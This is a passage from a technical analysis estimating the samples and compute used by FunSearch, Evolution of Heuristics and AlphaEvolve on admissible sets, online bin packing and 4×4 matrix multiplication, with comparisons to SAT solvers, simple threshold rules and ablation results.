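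### Replacing the language model

StarCoder did slightly worse than Codey. It never found the full I(15,10), but it found sets large enough to beat the old bound on the growth rate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that the exact choice of model matters little if the model has had enough training on code. They see the model as a source of varied, working programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

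Later users of FunSearch have reported similar results on other problems. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, the smaller GPT-4.1 nano slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 mini. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes a FunSearch project in pure mathematics that spent about $10 in total on calls to Mistral's models. Occasional trials of larger models brought no visible improvement. All these comparisons are between models that can write reasonable code, so they don't show that the model's proposals are unimportant.

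The random-mutation control tests that more directly. It keeps the skeleton and the evolutionary search but replaces the language model with hand-written rules for changing a program. Each mutation inserts a new variable at a random place and sets it to the result of a random operation, such as an addition, a logarithm or the sum of an array. It also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1 and may alter operations that take two values.

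The researchers let this version generate more than 50 million programs, but progress levelled off and none of its five runs came within 240 words of the full set. It isn't clear whether the 50 million is for each run or for all five together. Even if it is the total, each run had about 10 million programs, four times as many as each language-model run in the same plot, and the extra programs did not make up for the worse proposals.

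But the control did better than the researchers expected. By the formula for the bound, a set 240 words short of full size, with 2,763 words, gives a growth rate of 2.2191. That would beat both the old record of 2.2180 and the 2.2184 that FunSearch got from I(12,7). Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't give the exact size of the control's best set, but anything above about 2,230 words would have broken the old record. With the symmetric skeleton in place, random changes and selection by score may therefore have been enough for a new record. These rules could not find the full set, though, which may have required the language model.

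The rules were also a limited baseline. The published list of operations contains no comparisons, `if` statements or loops, whereas the FunSearch program that builds I(15,10) consists almost entirely of `if` statements inside three loops. Some of the listed functions can imitate comparisons, but only indirectly. The researchers tried to make the rules able to reproduce FunSearch's best programs and kept finding operations they had to add by hand. Their experiment shows that a language model saves much of this work, but a better set of rules might have narrowed the gap.

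### The comparison with a SAT solver

Tyrrell found his I(11,7) with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each nonzero digit is one variable, since it can be 1 or 2. I(11,7) has 2,310 variables, I(12,7) has 5,544 and I(15,10) has 30,030. To get an answer in reasonable time, Tyrrell added constraints he had worked out from smaller examples and what he called educated guesswork. One of them requires the first two nonzero digits of every word to differ.

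Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with CP-SAT, a modern solver, both with and without Tyrrell's constraints. For each set, they picked 10 variables at random and ran 1,024 copies of the solver, one for every way of fixing those variables. Each copy ran for at least 50 hours, for a total of at least 51,200 solver-hours for each set and version of the problem, compared with 7,680 evaluator-hours and 720 GPU-hours in the cost estimate for a FunSearch run.

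| Method | I(9,5) | I(10,6) | I(11,7) | I(12,7) | I(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | found | no | no | no | no |
| FunSearch | found | found | found | found | no |
| SAT solver with Tyrrell's constraints | found | found | found | no | no |
| FunSearch with symmetry | found | found | found | found | found |

The five columns provide less independent evidence than they seem to. As Pebody notes, a full-size admissible set I(n,w) contains smaller ones. Deleting the last position from the words that are nonzero there gives an I(n−1,w−1), and deleting it from the words that are zero there gives an I(n−1,w). Any method that finds I(12,7) therefore also gives I(11,7), I(10,6) and I(9,5) without further search.

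I(12,7) is the fairest comparison between FunSearch and the SAT solver. FunSearch found it without being told about the symmetry, and the solver failed even with Tyrrell's constraints and a lot of computing time. But Tyrrell had designed those constraints for smaller sets, and he warned that his use of a SAT solver was unlikely to be the most efficient. A solver also has to satisfy every condition before it returns a full set, while FunSearch can build on a program that produces most of one.

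For I(15,10), FunSearch used a symmetry that the CP-SAT solver was not given. The symmetry leaves only 2,432 candidates to choose from, so it would have made the solver's task much smaller too. Running CP-SAT on the symmetric version would show whether finding that set takes two million programs, or whether most of the difficulty disappeared once people had noticed the symmetry.

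## Online bin packing

FunSearch's result on online bin packing has no published program count. All ten runs that Romera-Paredes and colleagues report found a better packing rule than the two standard ones, so failed runs add little or nothing to the number of programs needed for the discovery, unlike in the search for the 512-point cap set. But the ten successes only put an upper limit on how many programs a run needed. Later experiments with other systems suggest that a few thousand samples are enough to find a rule of similar quality, and that far fewer are enough to beat the standard rules.

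### How the rules choose a bin

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. The first fit heuristic puts each item in the first bin that has room for it, while best fit puts it in the fullest bin that has room.

FunSearch evolves a function called `heuristic`. For each item, the skeleton finds the bins that have room, including empty ones, and gives the function the item's size and the space left in each bin. The function returns a score for every bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if several tie. Best fit takes one line in this format, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from that line.

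Their best function for one group of datasets, with bins of 150 and items of 20 to 100, is a list of thresholds. A bin scores between 1 and 4 if the item would leave at most 7 units of space, slightly less than 0.99 if it would leave 8 to 21, and 0.99 if it would leave more. An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even the largest item leaves 50 units. An item therefore never goes into a bin where it would leave 8 to 21 units.

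Suppose items of 80, 90, 50, 60, 70 and 100 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---:|---|---|
| 80 | opens bin A, 70 left | opens bin A, 70 left |
| 90 | opens bin B, 60 left | opens bin B, 60 left |
| 50 | bin B, 10 left | opens bin C, 100 left |
| 60 | bin A, 10 left | bin B, full |
| 70 | opens bin C, 80 left | bin A, full |
| 100 | opens bin D, 50 left | bin C, full |

Best fit and first fit both use four bins, while the evolved rule fills three bins completely. Best fit and the evolved rule differ on the third item. Best fit puts it in bin B, leaving a gap of 10 that can't be filled because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule puts it in a new bin and keeps the other two open for items that fit them better. This helps only if such items arrive. If the sequence had ended after the third item, the evolved rule would have used three bins and best fit two.

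### Ten successes in ten runs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on two kinds of data. The OR datasets come from OR-Library, a public collection of test problems, and have item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. The Weibull datasets use bins of capacity 100 and draw item sizes from a Weibull distribution, which is hump-shaped and similar to the distribution of sizes in many real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound on the number needed if all the items were known in advance.

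| Dataset | Items per instance | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull 5k | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull 10k | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull 100k | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Across all 20 OR1 instances, the evolved rule uses only about five fewer bins than best fit. On the largest Weibull instance, which needs roughly 40,000 bins, best fit uses about 1,500 too many, while the evolved rule uses about a dozen too many.

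For the Weibull data, Romera-Paredes and colleagues scored programs on five instances of 5,000 items each and kept a second set of the same size for validation. They excluded functions that explicitly used the number of bins, because such functions could suit the size of the training instances and fail on the test instances, which had up to 20 times as many items. For the OR data, they trained on instances of 120 items and chose the final function by its performance on instances of 250.

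The ten runs used the Weibull data. On the 10,000-item instances, the rules they found averaged 0.44 ± 0.11 per cent excess bins, against 4.20 per cent for first fit and 3.90 per cent for best fit. The published rule is somewhat better, at 0.32 per cent, but an average run already removes almost nine-tenths of best fit's excess, so picking a good run contributed very little to the improvement.

### Why ten successes don't give a count

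Romera-Paredes and colleagues give only one sample count, about a million, for their results in general. For bin packing specifically, they list a time limit of 300 seconds and a memory limit of 5 GB. The time limit doesn't help in estimating how many programs a run generated, because a working rule makes only 25,000 decisions across the five training instances and probably finishes in seconds. DeepMind also hasn't published a count for AlphaEvolve's work on a related problem, where it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

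If each of the ten runs did generate a million programs, their success shows only that every run beat best fit within a million programs. A run keeps its best program, so it counts as a success whether it beat best fit after 500 programs or after 900,000. The budget was therefore larger than all ten runs needed, by an unknown amount, whereas for the 512-point cap set it was smaller than most runs needed.

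The median number of programs that the ten runs had each generated when they first beat best fit on instances outside the training data would measure the difficulty of the task much better than the size of the budget does. The number generated when each run first got below, say, 1 per cent excess would also be useful, because coming close to the lower bound is a very different achievement from beating best fit. The search starts from best fit, so any improvement that carries over to new instances is enough to beat it.

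All ten runs succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 100 per cent for the success rate (Wilson's method). Even at the lower end, a success would take only about 1.4 runs on average.

### The 2,000 queries of Evolution of Heuristics

Other groups soon used bin packing to test systems that generate fewer programs. The best-known early example is EoH, from *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The model first describes an idea for a rule in words and then writes the code, and both go into later prompts. EoH keeps a population of 20 rules. In each generation it uses five kinds of prompt 20 times each, so 20 generations take 2,000 queries, plus about 20 for the first population. Each query asks for one rule, so it counts as one sample.

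Liu and colleagues contrast their few thousand queries with "around 1 million" for FunSearch, about 500 times as many. But the million is FunSearch's general figure, not a count for bin packing, and they don't compare how many samples each system needed to reach the same quality.

Their other experiments are more informative. The table shows the excess on Weibull instances of 5,000 items, where best fit's excess was 4.08 per cent.

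| Method | Model | Queries per run | Three runs | Average |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| EoH | GPT-3.5 | 2,000 | 0.68, 0.67, 0.62 | 0.66% |
| EoH | Gemini Pro | 2,000 | 0.92, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.71% |
| EoH | CodeLlama | 2,000 | 0.93, 0.62, 1.66 | 1.07% |
| EoH | DeepSeek | 2,000 | 1.01, 1.47, 1.75 | 1.41% |
| Sampling without evolution | GPT-3.5 | 10,000 | 2.76, 1.92, 2.65 | 2.44% |
| FunSearch | not listed | not listed | 0.94, 0.82, 1.15 | 0.97% |

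All 12 EoH runs easily beat best fit, as did all three runs that drew 10,000 samples from GPT-3.5 without feeding any of them back to the model. Beating best fit on this data therefore requires neither evolution nor a million samples.

Matching best fit may take only a few dozen queries. Liu and colleagues report that the score in one EoH run rose from 0.962 to 0.993 over 20 generations. The score is the lower bound divided by the number of bins used, so a rule that scores 0.962 uses about 3.95 per cent more bins than the lower bound. If that rule was the best in the first population, EoH had matched best fit after about 20 queries. FunSearch might have needed more, since its prompts contained less information. EoH's prompts explain the task and the goal in several sentences, and some include five earlier rules, compared with two in FunSearch's.

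Evolution matters much more for getting close to the lower bound. EoH used a fifth as many queries as sampling alone and had about a quarter of the excess. A version of EoH that evolved only code, as FunSearch does, averaged an excess of 2.57 per cent under the same settings, no better than the 10,000 unevolved samples. This is some evidence that FunSearch needed more than 2,000 samples to reach its result, and so that EoH did need fewer. But the reduction could be tenfold as easily as 500-fold. Measuring it would require running both systems with the same model and recording when each first fell below a given excess.

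EoH's best rule was better than FunSearch's in 11 of the 15 combinations of instance size and bin capacity that Liu and colleagues tried. FunSearch's was better in three, all with 10,000 items. One of these used the original bin capacity of 100, where FunSearch's rule had an excess of 0.33 per cent and EoH's 0.61 per cent. The two rules tied at an excess of 0.80 per cent on instances of 5,000 items with bins of 100, the setting in which both evolved.

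### Performance on other kinds of data

A search can also produce a rule that works only on data like its training instances. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a simpler version of their system evolved a rule that beat best fit on instances of 5,000 items, with an excess of 3.23 per cent. On instances of 1,000 items from the same distribution, the rule's excess was 149 per cent.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared five evolved rules, three from FunSearch and two from Liu's group, with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit had the lowest total excess, and FunSearch's threshold rule for the OR data came second. A shorter FunSearch rule won outright on one dataset but came eighth overall. FunSearch's Weibull rule was the worst of the ten on every dataset, including one with Weibull item sizes but different parameters.

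These results are consistent with the ten successful runs, because FunSearch selected the Weibull rule for one distribution and one bin capacity, while many of the 12 datasets have different capacities, far fewer items or sizes designed to be hard to pack. But the results do show that the rule's 0.03 per cent excess on 100,000 items depends on the kind of data it was selected for. Best fit works reasonably well without any information about the items to come, whereas anyone using an evolved rule would need a new search for each kind of data.

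Sim and colleagues argue that such narrow gains have to justify the considerable cost of the search, but they cite the estimated cost of the admissible-set experiment. If a few thousand samples are enough to find a new packing rule, cost is a much weaker objection than lack of generality.

### A rule with two thresholds

The evolved rules may also be more complicated than they need to be. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) worked out what FunSearch's rules do and replaced them with a rule that has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. If the item would leave at most *a* units of space in some bin, it goes in the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it goes in an open bin that would have at least *b* units left, chosen by a standard method such as first fit. If there is no such bin, the item goes in a new one.

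The threshold rule from the worked example already almost has this form. Herrmann and Pallez found that several of its 11 branches never affect the outcome. A simplified version with two thresholds used the same number of bins as the original on 69 per cent of 1,000 test instances and differed by one bin on the rest.

The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, which has no obvious purpose. The researchers compared its choices item by item with those of worst fit, which picks the emptiest bin with room. They concluded that it roughly puts each item in a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, otherwise in the emptiest bin if more than about 20 units would remain, and otherwise in a new bin. The number 20 appears nowhere in the code. They therefore dispute DeepMind's claim that FunSearch's programs tend to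 be interpretable, at least for this one.

After tuning, the two-threshold rule slightly outperformed the evolved rules on the distributions they had evolved for:

| Item sizes | *a* | *b* | Bins saved against FunSearch | Bins saved against best fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even spread, 20 to 100 | 5 | 24 | 0.71% | 2.71% |
| Weibull | 1 | 21 | 0.12% | 3.39% |

It also used 0.15 per cent fewer bins than EoH's rule on the Weibull data. Herrmann and Pallez report that all their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop. If both thresholds are whole numbers up to 50 and *a* is no larger than *b*, there are only about 1,300 pairs to try.

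Like the evolved rules, the simple rule keeps bins open for a better fit, which wastes space if too few items follow. On evenly spread sizes, best fit did better on average than FunSearch's threshold rule with fewer than 90 items. This probably explains why FunSearch gained so little on OR1, whose instances have 120 items, and much more on larger instances.

Herrmann and Pallez also question whether there was an open problem to solve. They found no earlier research on online packing for either of these distributions, so best fit was a general-purpose rule that nobody had tried to beat on this data. Davis, reviewing FunSearch in January 2024, could not determine whether first fit and best fit were the state of the art. The cap set record of 496, by contrast, came from mathematicians who were trying to find the largest set they could. If bin packing took few samples, that would partly be because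 best fit was easier to beat than the cap set record.

But without FunSearch, the discovery would have taken more than a search of 1,300 pairs of thresholds. Herrmann and Pallez arrived at the form of their rule by studying evolved programs, and they acknowledge that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the main idea in 2023, which is to use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave a larger space. As with the symmetry in admissible sets, the later search was small because people had learned where to look from an earlier one.

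## Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery, a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, has no published program count, and neither does FunSearch's bin-packing result. Novikov and colleagues explain how AlphaEvolve searched for the method, but not how many samples, runs or compute-hours the search took. Their general remarks suggest a few thousand samples per run. The total compute is much harder to estimate. It could be anywhere from about a thousand to a million compute-hours, because testing one program might take 100 compute-hours while another fails within a minute.

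### Strassen's method and tensor rank

The textbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications. Each of the four entries in the product is a sum of two terms, such as $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that uses seven, which Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026) write out in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*:

$$\begin{aligned}
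p_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & \qquad c_{11} &= p_1+p_4-p_5+p_7\\
p_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & c_{12} &= p_3+p_5\\
p_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & c_{21} &= p_2+p_4\\
p_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & c_{22} &= p_1-p_2+p_3+p_6\\
p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
p_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
p_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

For $c_{12}$, the sum $p_3 + p_5$ contains $a_{11}b_{22}$ once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so these cancel and leave $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of the textbook method's four, so it doesn't help with multiplying two small matrices of ordinary numbers. It saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add.

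Every method of this kind has the same form. Number the entries of each matrix in order, so that a 4×4 matrix has entries 1 to 16. Each multiplication combines some entries of A with some entries of B, and each entry of C is a combination of the results:

$$p_t = \Big(\sum_i u_{ti}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{tj}\,b_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_t w_{tk}\,p_t.$$

The method is correct if

$$\sum_t u_{ti}\,v_{tj}\,w_{tk} = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k,$$

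where $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the term $a_i b_j$ belongs in $c_k$ and 0 otherwise. $T$ is a tensor, in this case a three-dimensional table of numbers. The rank of $T$ is the smallest number of terms $t$ for which the equations have a solution, so it is also the smallest number of multiplications that any method of this form can use.

For 4×4 matrices, $T$ has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, of which 64 are 1. A method with 48 multiplications uses 48 vectors each for $u$, $v$ and $w$. Each vector has 16 entries, so the method has 2,304 numbers in all, which must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each entry of $T$. Finding such a method proves only that the rank of $T$ is at most 48. Even for 3×3 matrices, where the best known method uses 23 multiplications, nobody knows the minimum.

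Strassen's method also multiplies 4×4 matrices, by treating each one as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks. It needs seven products of blocks, and each of those takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49. This works because the formulas always keep the entry of A on the left and the entry of B on the right, and order matters when the entries are matrices. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed before AlphaEvolve, but these methods don't correspond to a decomposition of the tensor and can't be applied to blocks in this way.

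The saving compounds with each further level of blocks. Two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns have six levels of 4×4 blocks, so they take 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12 per cent fewer. For $n×n$ matrices, the number of multiplications grows like $n^{2.792}$ instead of $n^{2.807}$. Davis points out that it grows only like $n^{2.37}$ with the best theoretical methods, although these are completely impractical.

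### Complex numbers and the claim to be first

Some of the coefficients in AlphaEvolve's method are complex numbers. The method still gives the right answer for real matrices, but the sums it multiplies can be complex even then. Davis objected that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices.

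This objection soon lost its force. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* in June 2025, a month after the white paper. They used the fact that

$$AB = X\,(X^{-1}AY)(Y^{-1}BZ)\,Z^{-1}$$

for any invertible matrices X, Y and Z. Applying a method to the two matrices in brackets instead of to A and B gives another method with the same number of multiplications but different coefficients. With a suitable choice of X, Y and Z, every coefficient in AlphaEvolve's method becomes a fraction such as ½ or ¼. The new version needs 315 other operations, mostly additions, so multiplying a single pair of 4×4 matrices still takes far more steps than the textbook way, which has 64 multiplications and 48 additions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents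 a version with better numerical accuracy.

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for complex 4×4 matrices, which is more doubtful. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Kaporin's *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024) is a stronger challenge to the claim. He rewrote the equations above with several times fewer unknowns, solved them with a numerical least-squares method, and announced a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

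Kaporin's solution is numerical, and the reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* cites a separate check that the scheme is "exact up to the floating point tolerance". This is a weaker guarantee than exact equality, since some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer terms than an exact solution needs. Moran and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a valid method over the complex numbers, and they prove that no change of X, Y and Z gives it real coefficients. AlphaEvolve's method does have a real version, so it is not a rediscovery of Kaporin's. But a numerical solver found a method with 48 multiplications without a language model, so the difficulty of the problem can't fully explain the size of AlphaEvolve's search.

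A later search could also be much smaller. Dumas and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's 48 products form two families, one of 16 and one of 32, and that the method's symmetries generate each family from a single product. A search that used these symmetries would have to find only two products, or 96 numbers instead of 2,304. As with admissible sets, people noticed this structure only after a broader search had produced an example.

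### What AlphaEvolve evolved

AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the 48 products rather than writing them itself, much as it did for many of its mathematical constructions. The starting program used a standard gradient method. A program of this kind fills $u$, $v$ and $w$ with random numbers, then repeatedly measures how far the resulting sum is from $T$ and changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It often gets stuck at a small nonzero error and must then start again from other random numbers.

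To score an evolved program, the evaluator ran it on several matrix sizes, with several random seeds to vary the starting point. The solution had to be exact, so the evaluator rounded every number in it to the nearest integer or half-integer, turning 0.4997 into 0.5, for example. It was then possible to check whether the equations held exactly. Novikov and colleagues also asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt.

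For each matrix size, a program's score consisted of the lowest rank it reached and the share of seeds that reached that rank. The share helps separate programs with the same lowest rank, since rank is a whole number and seldom changes. If one program finds a method with 49 multiplications from 2 of 50 seeds and another does so from 10 of 50, neither has broken the record, but the second is the better search program and AlphaEvolve can build on it.

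The score also depends on luck. A program that reaches 48 from one seed in 100 on average has only about a 40 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in 50 seeds. Using more seeds makes the score more reliable, but each evaluation then takes more computation. The discovery itself needs only one successful seed, because anyone can check the resulting numbers without running the program again, whereas a bin packing rule has to keep working on new data.

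AlphaEvolve scored programs on several matrix sizes at once, so it is hard to say how many programs it needed to find the 48-multiplication method alone. It improved the best known method for 14 sizes, and the white paper doesn't say whether one run produced several of these improvements. At least one follows directly from another. To multiply a 4×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix, one can split the wider matrix in half and use the 4×4 method twice. With the new method this takes 96 multiplications, which is AlphaEvolve's record for this size. The old record was 98, twice the 49 multiplications of the earlier 4×4 method.

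### How an evaluation cascade saves computing

Running a gradient search on many sizes and from many seeds is slow, and most new programs aren't good enough to justify the full test, so AlphaEvolve used an evaluation cascade. Each new program first runs at a small scale, which catches programs that crash or produce nonsense. Programs that work move on to a set of test cases, and those with promising enough results move on to a harder set. The white paper doesn't specify the stages for matrix multiplication, but a fast one might use a few seeds on 2×2 matrices, where a good program should quickly find a method with seven multiplications.

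With three stages, the expected cost of testing one program is

$$c_1 + p_1c_2 + p_1p_2c_3,$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are the costs of the stages, $p_1$ is the share of programs that pass the first stage, and $p_2$ is the share of those that also pass the next one. Every program incurs the cost $c_1$, but only a fraction $p_1p_2$ incurs $c_3$.

This illustration uses 5,000 programs, stages that take 1 minute, 1 hour and 100 hours, and invented pass rates of 40 and 10 per cent.

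| Test | Programs tested | Programs that pass | Compute-hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 2,000 | 83 |
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 hours | 200 | – | 20,000 |
| All tests | | | 22,083 |

The average program costs about 4.4 hours, and the whole search about 22,000. Giving all 5,000 programs the 100-hour test would cost 500,000.

Nearly all of the compute time goes to the 200 programs that reach the 100-hour test, so the total depends heavily on how strict the one-hour test is. If 1 per cent of programs passed it instead of 10, the search would take about 4,000 compute-hours, and if 50 per cent passed, it would take about 102,000. The pass rate is likely to rise during a search unless the threshold rises too, because later programs are edits of better parents.

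A cascade can increase the number of samples a search needs while still reducing the total computing. Its early tests might discard a program that does badly on small matrices but is unusually good at 4×4. If they wrongly discarded half of the programs capable of reaching 48, the search would need about twice as many samples for each success. In the example, that would take 44,000 compute-hours, still less than a tenth of the compute-hours needed without a cascade.

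It also complicates the counting, because all 5,000 programs in the example were evaluated, but 3,000 of them got one minute each and only 200 got the full test.

### The 15 mutations

Novikov and colleagues publish one number for matrix multiplication, the 15 mutations it took to turn the starting program into an evolved one. Each mutation is one accepted edit in the chain from parent to child, so 15 is the length of the lineage. They show the difference between the two programs as an example of the changes that led to faster methods, so the evolved program may not be the one that found the method with 48 multiplications.

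The evolved program is about 150 lines longer than the original, which makes an average of 10 lines per mutation. The edits reach almost every part of the search:

- The optimizer changes from Adam, a common rule for adjusting numbers in gradient methods, to a variant that also shrinks them a little at each step.
- The starting values are smaller, and the program adds random noise to them as it runs, to the gradients and even to the target tensor.
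- A new penalty pulls the numbers towards integers and half-integers, and gets stronger as the search goes on. Another penalty discourages large values.
- Some values are replaced at random during the search, a step that the program calls "hallucination".
- The number of adjustable settings rises from 2 to 13.

Some of these changes may not have helped. The penalty for half-integers depends only on whichever part of a number, real or imaginary, is closer to a half-integer. A number whose real part is exactly a half-integer therefore escapes the penalty, however far its imaginary part is from one. This was almost certainly unintended, although a separate penalty for integers does take both parts into account. An edit can also survive because it came with a better one or because it did no harm, so we can't assume that all 15 mutations were useful ideas. Some useful ideas may also have come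 from outside the lineage, since each prompt contains other programs as inspiration.

The lineage shows that the search took at least 15 samples to reach this program, but it gives very little information about the total because it leaves out discarded samples, thousands of which could have come from any point along it. If one sample in 100 had produced an edit that stayed in the lineage, the search would have needed about 1,500 samples. At one in 500, it would have needed about 7,500. Neither rate comes from the white paper.

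The 15 steps limit how quickly the lineage could be finished, because each child needs a score before AlphaEvolve can choose it as a parent. If every program in the lineage had a 100-hour test on a single machine, 15 steps would take about two months. If each test were spread over 100 machines, it would take an hour, and the lineage could be finished within a day. Novikov and colleagues give this time saving as the reason for running evaluations in parallel. A gradient search is easy to split across machines because different seeds don't depend on each other.

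### A range for samples and compute-hours

The white paper's two general figures for AlphaEvolve, thousands of samples and a feasible evaluation cost of about 100 compute-hours per program, help to set a range. If they apply to matrix multiplication, and "thousands" means 1,000 to 10,000, a run would have cost roughly this many compute-hours:

| Average evaluation | 1,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
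|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 4.4 hours (the cascade above) | 4,400 | 22,000 | 44,000 |
| 100 hours | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The bottom row is best treated as an upper limit, because DeepMind used a cascade for this problem and it is very unlikely that every program received the most compute-intensive test. The top row is not a strict lower limit, because the average could be below an hour if most programs failed early. A few thousand samples and tens of thousands of compute-hours would be consistent with everything in the white paper, but so would a tenth as much computing or ten times as much.

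The unit is also vague. A compute-hour could be an hour on one processor core or on one of Google's specialized AI chips, which differ greatly in speed and price. The chips are more likely, because the evolved code is written for a library that runs on them. Unless the unit is known, the range can't be converted into a dollar cost like the one Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave for admissible sets.

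The table covers one run, and the total number of runs is unknown. If only one run in ten reached 48 multiplications, each success would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 samples on average. The 512-point cap set took 35 million samples per success, 350 times the upper figure, although each AlphaEvolve sample could lead to far more computing.

Any earlier attempts with other settings would add to the total. Davis notes that users can adjust AlphaEvolve's prompts and evaluation in many ways, and that finding the right settings may take experience and experimentation. He writes that it is "anybody's guess" how much of either went into these results. Novikov and colleagues report that the 48-multiplication algorithm came from a simple starting program, whereas for some other sizes they improved the results by adding their own ideas to the starting code. This means the 48-multiplication algorithm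 relied less on human help, but it doesn't rule out trial runs.

The number of seeds is also unknown. Each seed is one attempt to find a decomposition, so it counts as an inner candidate, not as a sample. If each of the 200 programs that reached the 100-hour test in the example had used 1,000 seeds, they would have made 200,000 attempts in total.

### What the ablations measure

The white paper also reports tests of AlphaEvolve with parts removed. The tests used matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

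| Version | What changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | nothing | both problems |
| No evolution | the model always sees the starting program | both problems |
| No context | the prompt has no added information about the problem | both problems |
| No meta prompts | the model doesn't improve its own instructions | matrices only |
| No full-file evolution | only the loss function, which measures the error, can change | matrices only |
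| Small model only | one small model replaces the mixture of models | matrices only |

Novikov and colleagues conclude that every part contributes significantly. The version without evolution is a fairer test of best-of-N than the one for FunSearch, because the model starts from a working gradient search that it can improve in a single step. FunSearch's repeated prompt contained only a function that returned zero. Repeated feedback still gave better results than the version without evolution. The version that could change only the loss function also did worse, which fits the published example, in which AlphaEvolve also edited the optimizer, the starting values and the settings.

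Readers can't work out the missing count from these results, because the plots show progress only against the share of the compute budget used. If the full method needed 40 per cent of the budget to match what another version achieved with all of it, they could calculate that it was 2.5 times as efficient, but not whether 40 per cent meant 400 samples or 4,000.

Two versions at the same point on the axis may have generated very different numbers of programs, because the axis shows the share of computing used, not the share of samples. A small model needs less computing per sample, so it can produce more samples with the same amount of computing. A version that writes many broken programs uses less computing on evaluation, because the cascade stops them early.

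The vertical axis combines the results for all the matrix sizes, so it doesn't show whether or when a run reached 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices. Each curve is an average of three runs with different random seeds. Even if plotted separately, three runs would be too few for a useful success rate. If all three had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) would run from 44 to 100 per cent.

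The ablations give a rough idea of how many runs DeepMind could do. They compared six versions with three runs each, or 18 runs on matrix multiplication if each run covered all the sizes. At a million compute-hours per run, they would have used 18 million compute-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 machines running for a year. That would be a lot of compute for a comparison, so it is evidence against the top of the range, but only weak evidence because the ablations may have had a much smaller compute budget than the search that found the 48-multiplication algorithm.

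## AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions

The program that found the 48-multiplication method was a search procedure, and each random seed gave it another attempt. AlphaEvolve found many of its other mathematical constructions in a similar way. Georgiev and colleagues describe 67 problems, but they mostly report effort in hours, days or loosely defined steps, not in samples. The best documented case is an autocorrelation inequality, for which the model calls cost a few dollars. At typical prices, that suggests a few hundred to three thousand samples.

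### Search mode

Georgiev and colleagues developed search mode after their first approach failed. On the first problem they tried, each model call produced one mathematical function, and waiting for the model slowed the search. To get more out of each call, they had the evaluator apply a fixed list of simple transformations to the function and score the thousands of resulting variations as well. This worked poorly because the fixed list restricted the search. In search mode, the model also writes the procedure for trying variations.

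Each evolved program gets a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds. It starts from the best construction found so far, tries to improve it, and receives the score of the best construction it finds. For a problem about sets of points, the program might move one point at a time, keep the moves that help, and start again from a different arrangement when it can't find any more improvements.

If $N$ programs each run for $B$ seconds and one inner candidate takes $\tau$ seconds on average to make and score, then

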